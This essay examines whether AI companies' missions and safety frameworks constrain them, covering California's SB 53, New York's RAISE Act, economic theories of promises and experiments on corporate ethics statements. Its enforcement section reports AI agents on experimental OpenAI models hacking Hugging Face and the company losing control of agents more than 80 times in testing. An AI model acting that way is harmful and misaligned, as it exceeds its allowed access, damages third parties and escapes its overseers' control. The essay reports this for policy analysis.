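Enforcement also depends on someone noticing when a company breaks its framework. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation complains in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and relies on the press, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. SB 53 does protect employees who work on severe risks if they report violations. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) is more favourable. It describes the law as a way of collecting evidence for later policy, in which the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and then checks their claims. But it agrees that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating those claims, and it leaves open how much detail frameworks should contain.

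### Enforcement and the Hugging Face attack

California does not appear to have collected any penalties under SB 53. Its largest known case against an AI developer relies on older laws, at least on the front page of the complaint.

In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. California sued OpenAI on 16 November. Hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days, according to the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. The complaint accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards, and cites California's unfair competition law and a nuisance statute. OpenAI replied that it was working on the problem and that "every major AI lab" faces it, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging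 Face hack* (2026).

SB 53 didn't cover the attack, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, calls that a mistake. The law requires companies to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and its definition of those incidents probably explains the gap. Three of the four kinds involve death, injury or a catastrophe, defined as more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to escape control, in a way that materially increases the risk of catastrophe. The attacks at the start of the complaint struck computers and databases, and a company can lose control of a model that way without the incident fitting any of the four kinds.

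Transparency reports wouldn't have helped either, because a company must publish one only when it releases a model to others. For models it uses internally, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, usually every three months. Those summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. The public therefore had no right to a description of the models that attacked Hugging Face, or of what OpenAI was building them to do.

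The state has also had trouble getting information by subpoena. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced the subpoena that the Attorney General's office served on OpenAI in late September. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refuses to describe all the incidents in detail. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the state as saying it has received "just a smattering of publicly available information" along with blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI has yet to answer these allegations in court. If they are accurate, the subpoena has given the state little information that was not already public.

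### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, closely follows SB 53, with the same thresholds for computing power and revenue and nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk. From 1 January 2027, all frontier developers must publish transparency reports on their models, and large ones must also register with the state and publish a safety framework, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). A company that already reports on its models in California can probably reuse much of what it has written.

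New York is stricter than California about reporting deadlines and repeat offences. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, although New York keeps these reports out of public records. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). The state's Attorney General announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

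An Illinois law that the governor signed on 6 July 2026 requires AI companies to have an independent third party audit their safety practices. No other American jurisdiction requires this, according to *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026). An auditor could check whether a company followed its framework without waiting for a leak. But an audit of safety practices wouldn't necessarily test whether the company had described its purposes honestly.

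### What these laws leave out

None of these laws requires a company to say how capable it ultimately wants its systems to become. The AI Act comes closest, by requiring a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model has passed, or will pass, 10^25 operations in training. The notice gives regulators early warning of that model but doesn't cover what the company hopes to build after it.

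SB 53 requires large developers to describe the thresholds they use to identify dangerous abilities and the safeguards they apply. It doesn't require them to stop training at any threshold. A company could comply with a framework that requires stronger security and more testing at each new level of ability but lets training continue.

The laws also tie disclosure to particular models, so they don't cover a company's overall aims. A company that wanted to automate all office work within five years could truthfully list "help with documents and spreadsheets" as the intended use of every model it released. It wouldn't have to say who should benefit from the plan or what would persuade it to stop. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the definitions of frontier models and developers, but the review doesn't cover the questions companies must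 answer.

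## Theory: when a published statement can restrain a company

Courts can enforce few of AI companies' published statements, so these statements mostly have to restrain the companies in other ways. Economists have described three: the company fears for its reputation, it pays in advance to be believed, or its own employees hold it to what it said. Economists, sociologists and lawyers have also described how each can fail.

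### Reputation

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when a firm will keep a promise that no court enforces. In their model, a firm sells goods whose quality buyers can't check before paying. It can cheat by charging for high quality and delivering low quality, but every buyer then hears about it and stops trusting the firm. The managers place no value on honesty itself, so they keep the promise only if the future profits they would lose by cheating are worth more than the one-time gain.

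In a perfectly competitive market the firm always cheats, because prices only just cover costs and it has no future profits to lose. It stays honest only if its price is above cost. At an interest rate of 5%, an extra profit of $10 million a year forever is worth $200 million today, so the firm would turn down a one-time gain of $150 million from cheating but accept one of $250 million.

Klein and Leffler assume that everyone learns of a breach. Outsiders often won't learn that an AI company has broken a promise, so the condition needs a probability. The company keeps its word if

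pL > G,

where p is the chance that outsiders detect the breach, L is what the company loses if they do, and G is what it gains by breaking the promise.

Suppose a company has promised three months of safety tests on a new model but would gain $200 million by releasing it after only one month. If people found out, it would lose $1 billion through cancelled contracts, departing staff and stricter regulation. With a 10% chance of detection, the expected loss is $100 million, which is less than the gain, so the promise doesn't restrain the company. It does so only when the chance of detection is above 20%, because the expected loss then exceeds $200 million.

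Vague wording lowers p, because outsiders have to discover what the company did and also agree that it broke the promise. Say they have a 30% chance of learning that the tests lasted one month. If the company promised "three months", everyone will call that a breach, and p is 0.3. If it promised "appropriate testing", they might agree only a third of the time that it was breached, and p falls to 0.1. The vaguer promise no longer binds the company, although outsiders are just as likely to find out how long the tests lasted.

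Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, examined twelve companies' safety frameworks and found that most used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps such as pausing development. Breaches are also harder to detect when a company measures its own compliance. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that AI laboratories define what safety means, judge whether they have met their own standards, and interpret the results. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) concludes that commitments need clear definitions and public verification to influence conduct.

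A right to amend the promise lowers L. The company could change "three months" to "one month" the week before the release. Even if everyone noticed (p = 1), it would have broken no promise and would face only criticism for the change. If that criticism cost $50 million, rewriting the promise would be well worth it. A promise therefore restrains the company only if breaking it and openly rewriting it would each cost more than the company stands to gain. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened over time without a clear justification. California requires large developers to justify material changes publicly, but this raises the cost of rewriting only if someone reacts. The rule's fines would add little to the $1 billion loss in the example.

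Reputation may protect the public less well than it protects shoppers. In one of Klein and Leffler's examples, a customer who gets a bad-tasting hamburger can stop buying from the seller. An AI company's customers may be glad to get a new model two months early, while most of the risk falls on people who have never paid the company anything. Much of L then has to come from regulators, employees and investors.

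Competition also raises G. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) illustrates this with a two-player game. Each round, a player who chooses the safe action loses 1 point and moves 1 step, while a player who chooses the unsafe action loses no points and moves 1.5 steps. The game lasts nine rounds on average, in which time an always-unsafe player moves 13.5 steps and an always-safe player moves 9. Winning the race earns 100 points, compared with 4 for each round's contest. A company that believes it is in a race like this, and that the winner will dominate the market permanently, has little reason to protect its reputation for a future in which it has lost. But if it expects to be one of several profitable companies for decades, as Klein and Leffler's honest firm does, its reputation is very valuable.

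### Signals and cheap talk

A statement can also help outsiders work out which companies to trust, but only if an insincere company would lose more by making it than a sincere one would. Suppose a reputation for refusing police work is worth $10 million to any maker of face-recognition software. Posting a ban on sales to the police is free, so a company that plans to make such sales next year will post one just as a sincere company will, and readers learn nothing from it.

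Suppose a company can sign a contract with a civil-rights group that makes it pay $30 million if it ever sells to the police. The sincere company signs because it expects to pay only legal fees, perhaps $1 million. The insincere company doesn't sign because it would have to pay $30 million for a reputation worth $10 million. Outsiders can therefore tell the two apart by whether they sign. The contract also gives the sincere company's directors a reason to keep the promise if they later change their minds.

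CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, describes four ways to make signals about AI costly. A government or company can tie its hands by making a public commitment that it would lose face by abandoning. It can sink money at the start, for example into test facilities, or take on continuing costs, such as long-term verification of its systems. Or it can pay up front for something that may repay the cost later, such as models that are easier to interpret.

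Public commitments, test facilities and ongoing verification probably differ a lot in how much they reveal about a company's sincerity. A public commitment constrains a company only if pL is large. A test facility costs sincere and insincere companies the same to build, so it may mainly show that the company is rich. Ongoing verification reveals more, because a company with something to hide has the most to lose from it.

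Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender gives up nothing to send it and nobody can verify it. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) studied such messages when the sender knows more than the receiver and wants a slightly different outcome. They found that the sender can credibly report only a range in which the truth lies, and that messages can convey more when the two sides' preferences are more alike.

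To see why, suppose a model's safety lies somewhere between 0 and 1, with every level equally likely, and only the company knows the level. A regulator decides how freely the company may release the model, also on a scale from 0 to 1, and wants that freedom to equal the model's safety. The company always wants 0.1 more freedom than that. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the freedom granted and the freedom it wants.

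If the regulator believed exact figures, the company would add 0.1 to every figure it gave. The regulator would come to expect this and stop taking exact figures literally. The company can credibly convey only whether safety is below or above 0.3. The regulator then picks the middle of the range, either 0.15 or 0.65. A company whose model is at exactly 0.3 wants 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it gains nothing by lying. A company with a less safe model prefers 0.15, and one with a safer model prefers 0.65. If companies wanted 0.25 more freedom instead of 0.1, the regulator would do best to ignore them.

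A vague statement therefore isn't always evasive, because sometimes a rough claim is all a company can make believable without evidence. At the extremes, MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* explains, free messages can reveal everything when the two sides want the same outcome and reveal nothing useful when one side's gain is the other's loss.

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats cheap talk as one end of a range. At the other end is verifiable disclosure, in which a speaker can withhold information but can't lie. California bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which moves statements on that subject away from cheap talk. Mission statements remain close to cheap talk, since hardly anything could prove them false. Because Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all say they want to benefit humanity, those words don't distinguish the three companies.

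### What a mission does inside a company

Employees see much that outsiders can't, and some of them joined because of the mission. Henderson and Van den Steen (2015), in *Why Do Firms Have "Purpose"?*, argue that a social purpose can make a firm more profitable by attracting people who want to be, and to be seen as, the sort of person who works there. These employees work harder and accept lower wages. But this works only if carrying out the purpose costs the firm money. Otherwise any firm could adopt it, and working for one that had would be little evidence of what sort of person someone is.

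*Organizational Higher Purpose, Employee Effort, and Firm Financial Performance* (Thakor, 2025) models companies in which all employees care about the purpose, but some owners only pretend to. An employee looks for a project. The owner learns whether its payoff would be high, medium or low, then decides whether to fund it. Every owner funds projects with a high payoff and rejects those with a low one. A project with a medium payoff loses money, so only an owner who cares enough about the purpose will fund it, and this is the only case in which the purpose constrains the company.

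Thakor finds that when employees can't tell sincere owners from pretenders, the pretenders always make more money, because they get a motivated workforce without funding money-losing projects. When wages reveal which owners are sincere, a purpose-driven firm can earn more than a pretender, unless its owner cares so much about the purpose that the losses on those projects exceed the gains from employees' extra effort.

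Public pressure to have a purpose can make the problem worse. In Thakor's model, firms that care only about profit will spend money to hide it if the stigma is strong enough. *Purpose, Profit and Social Pressure* similarly finds that pressure distorts every firm's spending on its purpose and can leave everyone worse off.

Employees can also cite a published promise when they object to a decision. An engineer who tells her manager that a release feels rushed is only offering an opinion, but if she points out that the company promised three months of tests and has done one, the manager has to explain a breach. Colleagues who have never met can unite around the same promise, which makes it easier to organise protests like the one by Google staff over military work.

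This works less well with a broad mission, because both sides of an argument can cite it. In *Taming the Corporate Leviathan*, Bennett and Claassen argue that a corporate purpose is abstract, that people have to keep interpreting it, and that different groups gain from different readings. They therefore disagree with scholars who hope a stated purpose will supply objective criteria for judging executives, whoever applies them. They think a purpose needs institutions that hold the company accountable to the public. Employees who believe in the mission can argue for their reading, but it will prevail only if they have some power over the decision.

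### Decoupling

Organisations often adopt a policy because outsiders expect it, then carry on working much as before. Sociologists call this decoupling. In the classic account, from the 1970s, a firm without a safety department looks negligent to courts and insurers, so it creates one. Following every rule the department wrote would slow production, so managers let daily work depart from the policy. They keep goals vague, avoid close inspection, and count procedures instead of results, as a hospital might record treatments but not cures. Outsiders often go along with this because checking is expensive and the department reassures them.

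A company's practice can depart from its published statements without anyone lying. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking It or Muddling Through?*, studied 17 multinational companies through 359 interviews and found that firms under identical pressures decoupled policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Where local units responded without coordination from the top, the gap could be deliberate or could arise without intent. An AI company's policy team might sincerely promise to test every major model, while its product team, which never read the promise, classifies the new one as a minor update.

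*From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* describes a less familiar kind of decoupling, in which an organisation carries out its policy faithfully but the policy doesn't achieve its purpose. A laboratory could run every test it promised, but the tests could be ones that a dangerous model would pass. An auditor who compared the laboratory's conduct with its framework would find nothing wrong. The article argues that this kind of decoupling is now more common and more consequential, and that it leads organisations to grow more complex, reform themselves endlessly, and divert resources from their main goals.

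### Promises that keep regulation away

A company may also restrain itself to prevent legislation. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, argue that this can work because campaigning for a law is expensive. Suppose a law would be worth $100 million to the public and the campaign to pass it would cost $30 million. If the industry voluntarily provides $75 million of the benefit, the law would add only $25 million, so the campaign is no longer worth running. The industry avoids enforcement and the cost of providing the remaining quarter of the benefit.

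The company in this example does hold back, and the public gets most of what it wanted without having to campaign. Maxwell and colleagues found that firms released fewer toxic chemicals when the threat of regulation grew, measuring that threat by membership in conservation groups. But it is the threat that restrains the firms, so they could relax once it had passed. A promise could also weaken the threat too much. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* reports experiments in which fairly modest voluntary programmes dissuaded voters, activists and officials from seeking stricter rules, most strongly when a whole industry joined.

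AI safety frameworks only partly fit this account. Companies first wrote them voluntarily, but California then required large developers to publish frameworks and follow them. Lawmakers there built on the companies' promises. The promises may still have made the law milder, since it lets each company write its own rules.

### Amoral drift

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales coined the term "amoral drift" for public companies' tendency to drop their social commitments over time. Suppose a bidder offers to buy a clean company at a high price and make it more profitable by polluting. A shareholder who owns one share in ten million may dislike pollution but knows that her decision won't affect the outcome, so she sells. Enough others reason the same way for the bidder to win. Directors who want to keep their jobs therefore start polluting before a bidder appears. Many directors also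 believe, wrongly in Hart and Zingales's view, that the law obliges them to maximise profit.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, which the Harvard Law Review published in 2025, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic prepared for this threat but left themselves open to another. They shielded their boards from shareholders but gave large stakes in future profits to employees and to the technology companies that supply their computing power. These "superstakeholders" want profit as much as any shareholder does, and they have more leverage because the company can't operate without them.

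In early 2024, OpenAI let employees sell shares at a price that valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. Microsoft, its investor and supplier, could cut off OpenAI's access to servers, which Sam Altman once said would leave its work "effectively paralyzed". The chapter presents Altman's dismissal and return in November 2023 as a case of these groups overpowering a board that owed no duty to shareholders.

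It presents this reading as speculative. Employees who threatened to leave may have been protecting their shares, but they may also have trusted Altman more than the board or thought that he served the mission better. In Henderson and Van den Steen's theory, employees are the people most attached to the purpose, so they would be its natural defenders. Both theories could be right about different employees, or about the same employee at different times, since her motives could change once her shares are worth $5 million.

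The chapter considers tying employees' shares to safety goals. But safety is hard to measure, and a researcher whose shares vest in three years may be working on a danger that is decades away. The chapter also considers bonds that a company needn't repay if it meets its social goals, and debt that turns into shares if it abandons its mission. Selling either would raise cash to pay employees and suppliers, so the company could give them less equity. The difficulty is finding enough investors willing to accept a poor return for a good cause.

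### Telling the accounts apart

The most useful comparison is between promises that outsiders can check and promises that only employees can check. If reputation is the main restraint, a company will keep the promises outsiders can check and neglect the others, such as limits on models it uses internally. If its employees are the main restraint, it will keep those too, at least where many employees would notice a breach. Signalling theory predicts that companies that accepted burdensome checks will behave better than those that published similar statements without them, including on matters the checks don't cover.

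Timing helps identify promises that companies made to prevent regulation. These should appear as a bill advances and weaken after it fails, even if the technology and the competition have not changed. A promise that weakens just after a rival releases a better model fits the reputation account, because G has risen. It also fits amoral drift, because employees and suppliers want the company to catch up. Knowing who asked for the change helps distinguish the two explanations. If drift is the cause, the pressure should come from people with large stakes in the company's profits, and employees who receive only a salary should mind delays less.

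Internal records are the best evidence of decoupling. If a framework governs releases, the people who set release dates will discuss it before they decide, and will sometimes move the date. The release team will hardly mention a decoupled framework, even as the policy staff write about it at length. These records rarely become public unless a court or a whistleblower releases them. They also wouldn't reveal that a company was faithfully running useless tests. Someone could discover that only by checking whether the tests catch models already known to be dangerous.

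## Experiments and statistical studies of companies outside AI

To test whether a mission statement constrains behaviour, researchers need to know what would have happened without it. Experimenters show a statement to some people, chosen at random, and withhold it from others. If the groups are large enough, the statement probably caused any clear difference in their behaviour. AI companies' missions aren't assigned at random, but researchers have run such experiments on software developers, online workers and people playing managers. Other researchers have compared companies that made a promise with similar companies that didn't.

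### A code of ethics for software developers

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computer scientists, publishes a code of ethics intended as a basis for ethical decisions. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM’s Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested the code on 63 students and 105 professional developers. Each participant imagined joining a fictional company as its lead developer. The researchers told about half that the company's culture was built on strong ethical standards. They told the rest that it was built on the ACM code, and gave them a short version and a link to the full text.

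Everyone then read 11 scenarios on topics such as collecting users' data and being honest with customers. For each, they chose between two actions or said they were unsure. The researchers took most scenarios from questions developers had posted online. Another resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software reduced a diesel car's pollution only when it detected an emissions test.

Seeing the code made no statistically significant difference in any scenario, for students or professionals. In the Volkswagen scenario, 21 of the 49 professionals who saw the code said they would write the cheating software, as did 21 of the 56 who didn't see it. The result was the same when the researchers left out students who had hardly looked at the background page.

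This is weaker evidence against codes than it first appears. The comparison group had also heard that the company cared about ethics, so the experiment compared a detailed code with a one-line assurance, not with no statement at all. The groups were also so small that if the code had persuaded one professional in ten to change an answer, the experiment would usually have missed it. And participants only said what they would do, and their answers had no consequences for them. McNamara and colleagues cite six earlier experiments in other fields that found fewer unethical decisions when people had a code, and two that found no effect.

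None of the 19 students who mentioned the real Volkswagen scandal afterwards had agreed to write the software, while 12 of the other 44 had. Knowledge of the scandal wasn't randomly assigned, so the students who knew about it may simply have been more careful. But an example with a known penalty plausibly teaches more than a general rule.

### Workers who could cheat their employer

Two teams of researchers studied real behaviour by posing as employers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short online jobs for small fees, and giving workers a chance to cheat. Both told some workers about the employer's good works, which companies call corporate social responsibility. One team found that this made workers cheat more, and the other found that it made them cheat less.

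In *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, List and Momeni (2021) hired more than 1,500 workers and found that 24% more of them shirked when the employer advertised its social responsibility. An earlier version with the same title (List and Momeni, 2017) details the design. Each worker had to transcribe ten scanned images of short German texts. The employer paid a tenth of the wage in advance, and workers could mark an image as unreadable and skip it without losing any money. The researchers knew which images were readable, and they counted workers as cheaters if they lied about an image or took the advance and never finished the job.

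After accepting the job, some workers read that the firm donated the equivalent of 5% of its wage bill to UNICEF's education programmes. Of the workers who read this message, 25.9% cheated, compared with 20.9% of those who did not. The message therefore increased cheating by 24% in relative terms, or by about five workers in every hundred.

List and Momeni attribute this to moral licensing, the tendency of people who feel they have done something good to allow themselves something bad. To test this, they told some workers that the firm gave the money "on behalf of all workers who help us with this project". Of these workers, 27.1% cheated, compared with 24.7% of those told only that the firm donated. The increase over workers who saw no message was statistically significant only for the first group, but the difference between the two groups could easily be chance. List and Momeni also accept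 that workers might have assumed a charitable employer was lenient and unlikely to check.

They also tested what happens when an employer gives part of its wage budget to charity. When the full $1.26 per worker went on wages, 19.8% of workers cheated. When the wage was $0.90 and the rest went to charity, 30.0% cheated. The lower wage may explain much of this difference, since nobody worked for $0.90 without the donation. The result may not contradict Henderson and Van den Steen's theory that people will accept less pay to work for a purpose they value, because in that theory people choose the employer for its purpose, whereas these workers learned about the donation only after accepting the job.

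In *Corporate Social Responsibility and Employee Misconduct*, Burbano and Chiles (2018) hired 697 workers to each make five market-research calls for an invented eyeglasses company. They owned all five phone numbers and let every call go to voicemail, so they knew who was lying. About 45% of the workers attempted no calls but reported making all five.

Some workers read that the company gave a pair of glasses to a child in a developing country for every pair it sold, while others read about a buy-one-get-one-free offer. The researchers also asked some workers in each group to sign a pledge to report their calls honestly. Compared with workers who got neither the charity message nor the pledge, those who got only the message falsely reported 0.65 fewer calls out of five, and those who signed only the pledge falsely reported 0.54 fewer. Combining the two added little. Neither the message nor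 the pledge reduced a bolder kind of lie, in which workers invented a customer's answers to claim a 25-cent bonus.

For the published version, *Mitigating Gig and Remote Worker Misconduct*, Burbano and Chiles (2022) ran a new and much larger experiment without a pledge. They analysed 3,907 workers who had to paste information into the contact forms of five interior designers' websites, which the researchers also owned. Some workers read that the employer gave 5% of its profits to improve the community and the environment, and others read that it tried to be honest, ethical and fair. The table compares the share of workers who cheated on the main task with the share in List and Momeni's experiment, among workers who weren't warned of checks.

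| What workers read about the employer | Copying German text | Filling in contact forms |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about its values | 20.9% | 22.0% |
| It gives to good causes | 24.7% | 18.8% |
| It gives on the workers' behalf | 27.1% | Not tested |
| It tries to be honest, ethical and fair | Not tested | 20.4% |

The differences in the contact-form experiment are small enough to be due to chance, but they become clearer, at roughly three to five percentage points, once the researchers adjust for workers' characteristics. Nearly all of the effect came from the third of workers whose characteristics, such as a poor approval rating on the website, suggested they were likely to cheat. The messages made no detectable difference to the rest.

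The researchers also told half the workers that they would check 5% of the jobs. This warning had a less certain effect than the statements of values on the main task, where the employer had no obvious way to check. On the bonus task, where checks were more believable, 10.7% of workers who read neither kind of message lied. That fell to 6.9% with the warning alone, 7.6% with the ethical message alone and 8.7% with the charity message alone. Once workers expected checks, telling them about the employer's values had little further effect. Burbano and Chiles suspect that the warning damaged trust, because 72% of workers who received it agreed that the employer trusted its workers, compared with 78% of those who did not. Even so, the lowest rate of lying, 6.0%, was among workers who received both the warning and the charity message, so the results do not support dropping checks to protect trust.

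### Why the two teams disagree

Burbano and Chiles think the results differ because of who gets the credit. Their messages praised the employer, while List and Momeni's clearest result came from telling workers that the donation was made on their behalf. If people feel licensed to cheat by their own good deeds but not by their employer's, that would explain both results. In both of Burbano and Chiles's experiments, workers who said that they volunteered or gave to charity were also more likely to cheat in some way. This is weak support, though, because people who lie to an employer may also exaggerate their generosity in a survey.

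The source of the money may matter too. List and Momeni described their donation as a percentage of the wage bill for a job that paid $1.20, so some workers may have thought the firm should have paid them the money instead. Burbano and Chiles's employers donated from their sales or profits. The risks of cheating also differed. List and Momeni approved everyone on the website before the task began, so cheating couldn't hurt a worker's rating, while Burbano and Chiles's workers could reasonably fear losing both their pay and their rating. Neither team varied these features, so nobody knows how much they affected the results.

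Workers may also react badly to a message they don't believe. Before hiring anyone, Burbano and Chiles asked about 200 full-time American employees how likely they would be to lie in the eyeglasses job. The charity message lowered the stated likelihood of lying among people who agreed the employer was "doing good" and raised it among people who didn't. However, the researchers asked whether the employer was doing good after asking about lying, and people who had just admitted they would lie to a company had a reason to think badly of it.

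Another explanation is that an employer's charity hardly affects cheating. In the only closely comparable rows of the table, the message raised cheating by 3.8 points in one experiment and lowered it by 3.2 in the other, and neither change is statistically significant on its own. Statements like these probably sway at most a few workers in a hundred, toward or away from cheating depending on details the employer may not notice.

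### How a mission is worded

The messages in those experiments were about good works, but a mission can also influence people through its tone, according to *The Motivation of Mission Statements* (Kanze, Conley and Higgins, 2019). The paper distinguishes two ways of pursuing a goal: "locomotion", in which people want to get moving and keep moving, and "assessment", in which they want to compare the options and choose correctly. Words such as "speed", "dare" and "momentum" fit locomotion, while "review" and "consider" fit assessment.

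The researchers began with American franchises, chains such as 7-Eleven whose outlets mostly belong to local owners. They compared 148 franchises that a federal agency had accused of employment discrimination, in cases settled over a ten-year period, with 411 from a magazine's list of leading franchises that had faced no such accusation. The accused franchises used more locomotion words and fewer assessment words in their mission statements. The wider the gap between the two kinds of words, the more likely a franchise was to have been accused, and the more accusations it had faced.

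That doesn't show that the wording of the mission statements caused the discrimination. A company run by impatient people will probably write a mission statement that sounds impatient and also make careless decisions about its staff. Rewriting the statement would leave the same people in charge. Large chains also have more employees who might complain.

Kanze and colleagues therefore ran two experiments in which people played franchise managers and faced decisions drawn from real discrimination cases. The researchers randomly gave each person a mission statement full of either locomotion words or assessment words. Those who read the locomotion version made significantly more decisions that broke discrimination law, although the vast majority said they already knew about rules against discrimination at work. HRM's *Mission statements are more valuable than you might think*, a trade magazine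 article, puts the increase at four times. The researchers think the locomotion wording made people want to finish quickly, so they gave less thought to ethical standards.

Kanze and colleagues found an effect where McNamara and colleagues found that an explicit code of ethics made no difference, but the two studies made very different comparisons. In McNamara and colleagues' study, both groups read about a company that cared about ethics, and only the amount of detail varied. Kanze and colleagues compared two opposing texts, each without any words of the other kind, which makes an effect much easier to find. Because every participant read one of these two texts, their study also can't show whether a thoughtful mission improves decisions or a hasty one makes them worse.

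Real missions often mix the two kinds of language. HRM reports that some franchises with clean records used both in equal amounts, which the researchers took as a sign that each can offset the other. If they are right, a company that wants to move fast can say so in its mission, but it should give careful review as much space as speed.

### Companies that signed a promise to everyone

In August 2019, the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large American companies, replaced its statement on the purpose of a corporation, which had put shareholders first. In the new statement, 181 chief executives committed to delivering value to customers, employees, suppliers and communities as well. This promise is about as close as ordinary business comes to a mission to benefit humanity, because it was broad, cost nothing to make and could not be enforced.

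*Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?* (Raghunandan and Rajgopal, 2024) compared companies that signed the Business Roundtable's 2019 Statement on the Purpose of a Corporation with similar companies that didn't. The signatories had committed more violations of environmental and labour law, and their record did not improve after they signed.

Those two findings help show which companies sign and whether signing constrains them. Suppose that signatories averaged ten violations a year both before and after 2019, while similar companies averaged six throughout. The gap would show that companies with more violations tended to sign, but not that signing made them behave worse, because companies chose whether to sign, and one with a bad record has more to gain from a good statement. Some of the gap might also come from regulators watching the most prominent companies more closely. The unchanged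 rate among signatories is better evidence about constraint. If the statement had changed how they treated their workers, their violations should have fallen relative to those of companies that didn't sign.

This evidence isn't conclusive, though. The pandemic disrupted workplaces within months of the signing, and regulators may take years to find and punish a violation. A company could also have kept its promise in ways that no regulator records, for example by paying suppliers sooner.

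For *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2020), Bebchuk and Tallarita asked companies that had signed the statement who had approved the decision. Of the 48 that replied, 47 said their board of directors had not approved it. A board normally approves major changes of direction, so the chief executives probably didn't expect the statement to bring one.

In a later article, *Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?* (2022), Bebchuk and Tallarita read the signatories' governance guidelines, bylaws, shareholder filings and pay policies from the two years after the statement. Many companies had updated their guidelines, but they generally hadn't raised the standing of stakeholders other than shareholders, and most kept language that put shareholders first. Directors' pay still depended heavily on the share price. When shareholders asked companies to carry out the statement,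 companies replied that signing it didn't require them to change.

Documents alone can't prove that nothing changed, because a company can treat its workers better without editing its bylaws. But they show what directors were told to aim for and what they were paid for. A director who wanted to close a polluting plant at the shareholders' expense would have found no more support in them than before.

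When the Roundtable published the statement, it explained that its older language no longer described how its members were already trying to create value for everyone. If so, nobody should have expected new bylaws or a sudden fall in violations. This is a better defence against the charge of hypocrisy than against the charge that the statement doesn't constrain companies, because a statement that only describes what they already do gives them no reason to change. The explanation also fits poorly with Raghunandan and Rajgopal's finding that signatories broke environmental and labour law more often than their peers.

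### Missions, profits and what employees see

Most statistical research on mission statements is about whether they help companies make money. Desmidt, Prinzie and Decramer (2011), in *Looking for the Value of Mission Statements*, pooled about 20 years of this research and found a small positive association between mission statements and financial performance. Statisticians often call a correlation small if it is about 0.1, which would account for only 1% of the variation between companies. The size of the association depended on how researchers measured missions and performance.

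Even a large association between mission statements and profits would be weak evidence that the statements constrain companies. Successful companies can afford consultants to write their missions, so the profits may have come before the statements. More importantly, a mission that constrains a company sometimes makes it turn down money, which a researcher who measured the mission's value by profits would count as a failure.

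Research on how missions work is more useful here. Bart, Bontis and Taggar (2001) surveyed managers at 83 large American and Canadian organisations and found that a mission was linked to performance mainly through employees' behaviour. That behaviour depended on how committed people were to the mission and how far the organisation had aligned its structure, policies and procedures with it. The managers were describing their own organisations, and those who believed in the mission may have overestimated its influence. But the result makes sense, since a mission that praises caution will have little effect if the company promotes whoever releases products first.

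HRM reports that researchers at Old Dominion University similarly found no association between motivational phrases in mission statements and better financial results. They suggested that such phrases often have little to do with what companies reward, for example through bonuses.

Some evidence links what mission statements say to what companies do. Kanze and colleagues cite a study of 75 organisations in which Bart found that those whose missions mentioned standards of behaviour were more likely to practise them. They also cite Bartkus and Glassman, who found that companies whose missions mentioned diversity took more action on it. Both results are correlations, and a company that already cares about diversity is more likely to mention it. The results are evidence that the companies were consistent, and perhaps sincere, but they can't show that the words changed what the companies did.

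Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales (2015), in *The Value of Corporate Culture*, collected the values that large American companies listed on their websites, which often included innovation, integrity and respect. They found no relationship between these lists and the companies' performance. They then used surveys that asked employees whether managers were honest and whether managers' actions matched their words. Companies that scored well on these questions were more productive and profitable, had better labour relations and attracted job applicants more easily.

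One would expect this contrast if companies advertise values whether or not they follow them. Any company can put "integrity" on its website, but it can't easily make thousands of employees tell a survey that its managers keep their word. Here too the cause could run the other way, since people are more likely to trust their managers when the company is doing well and their jobs feel safe. The method is still worth copying. An outside organisation could survey an AI company's staff anonymously every year on whether the company follows its safety framework when a deadline is close, and publish the answers.

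### How far the results apply to AI companies

The Roundtable studies apply most directly to the missions of AI companies, because a promise to benefit humanity is much like a promise to serve everyone, and a chief executive can make either without giving anything up. The studies apply less well to safety frameworks, which are more specific and which California can fine large developers for ignoring.

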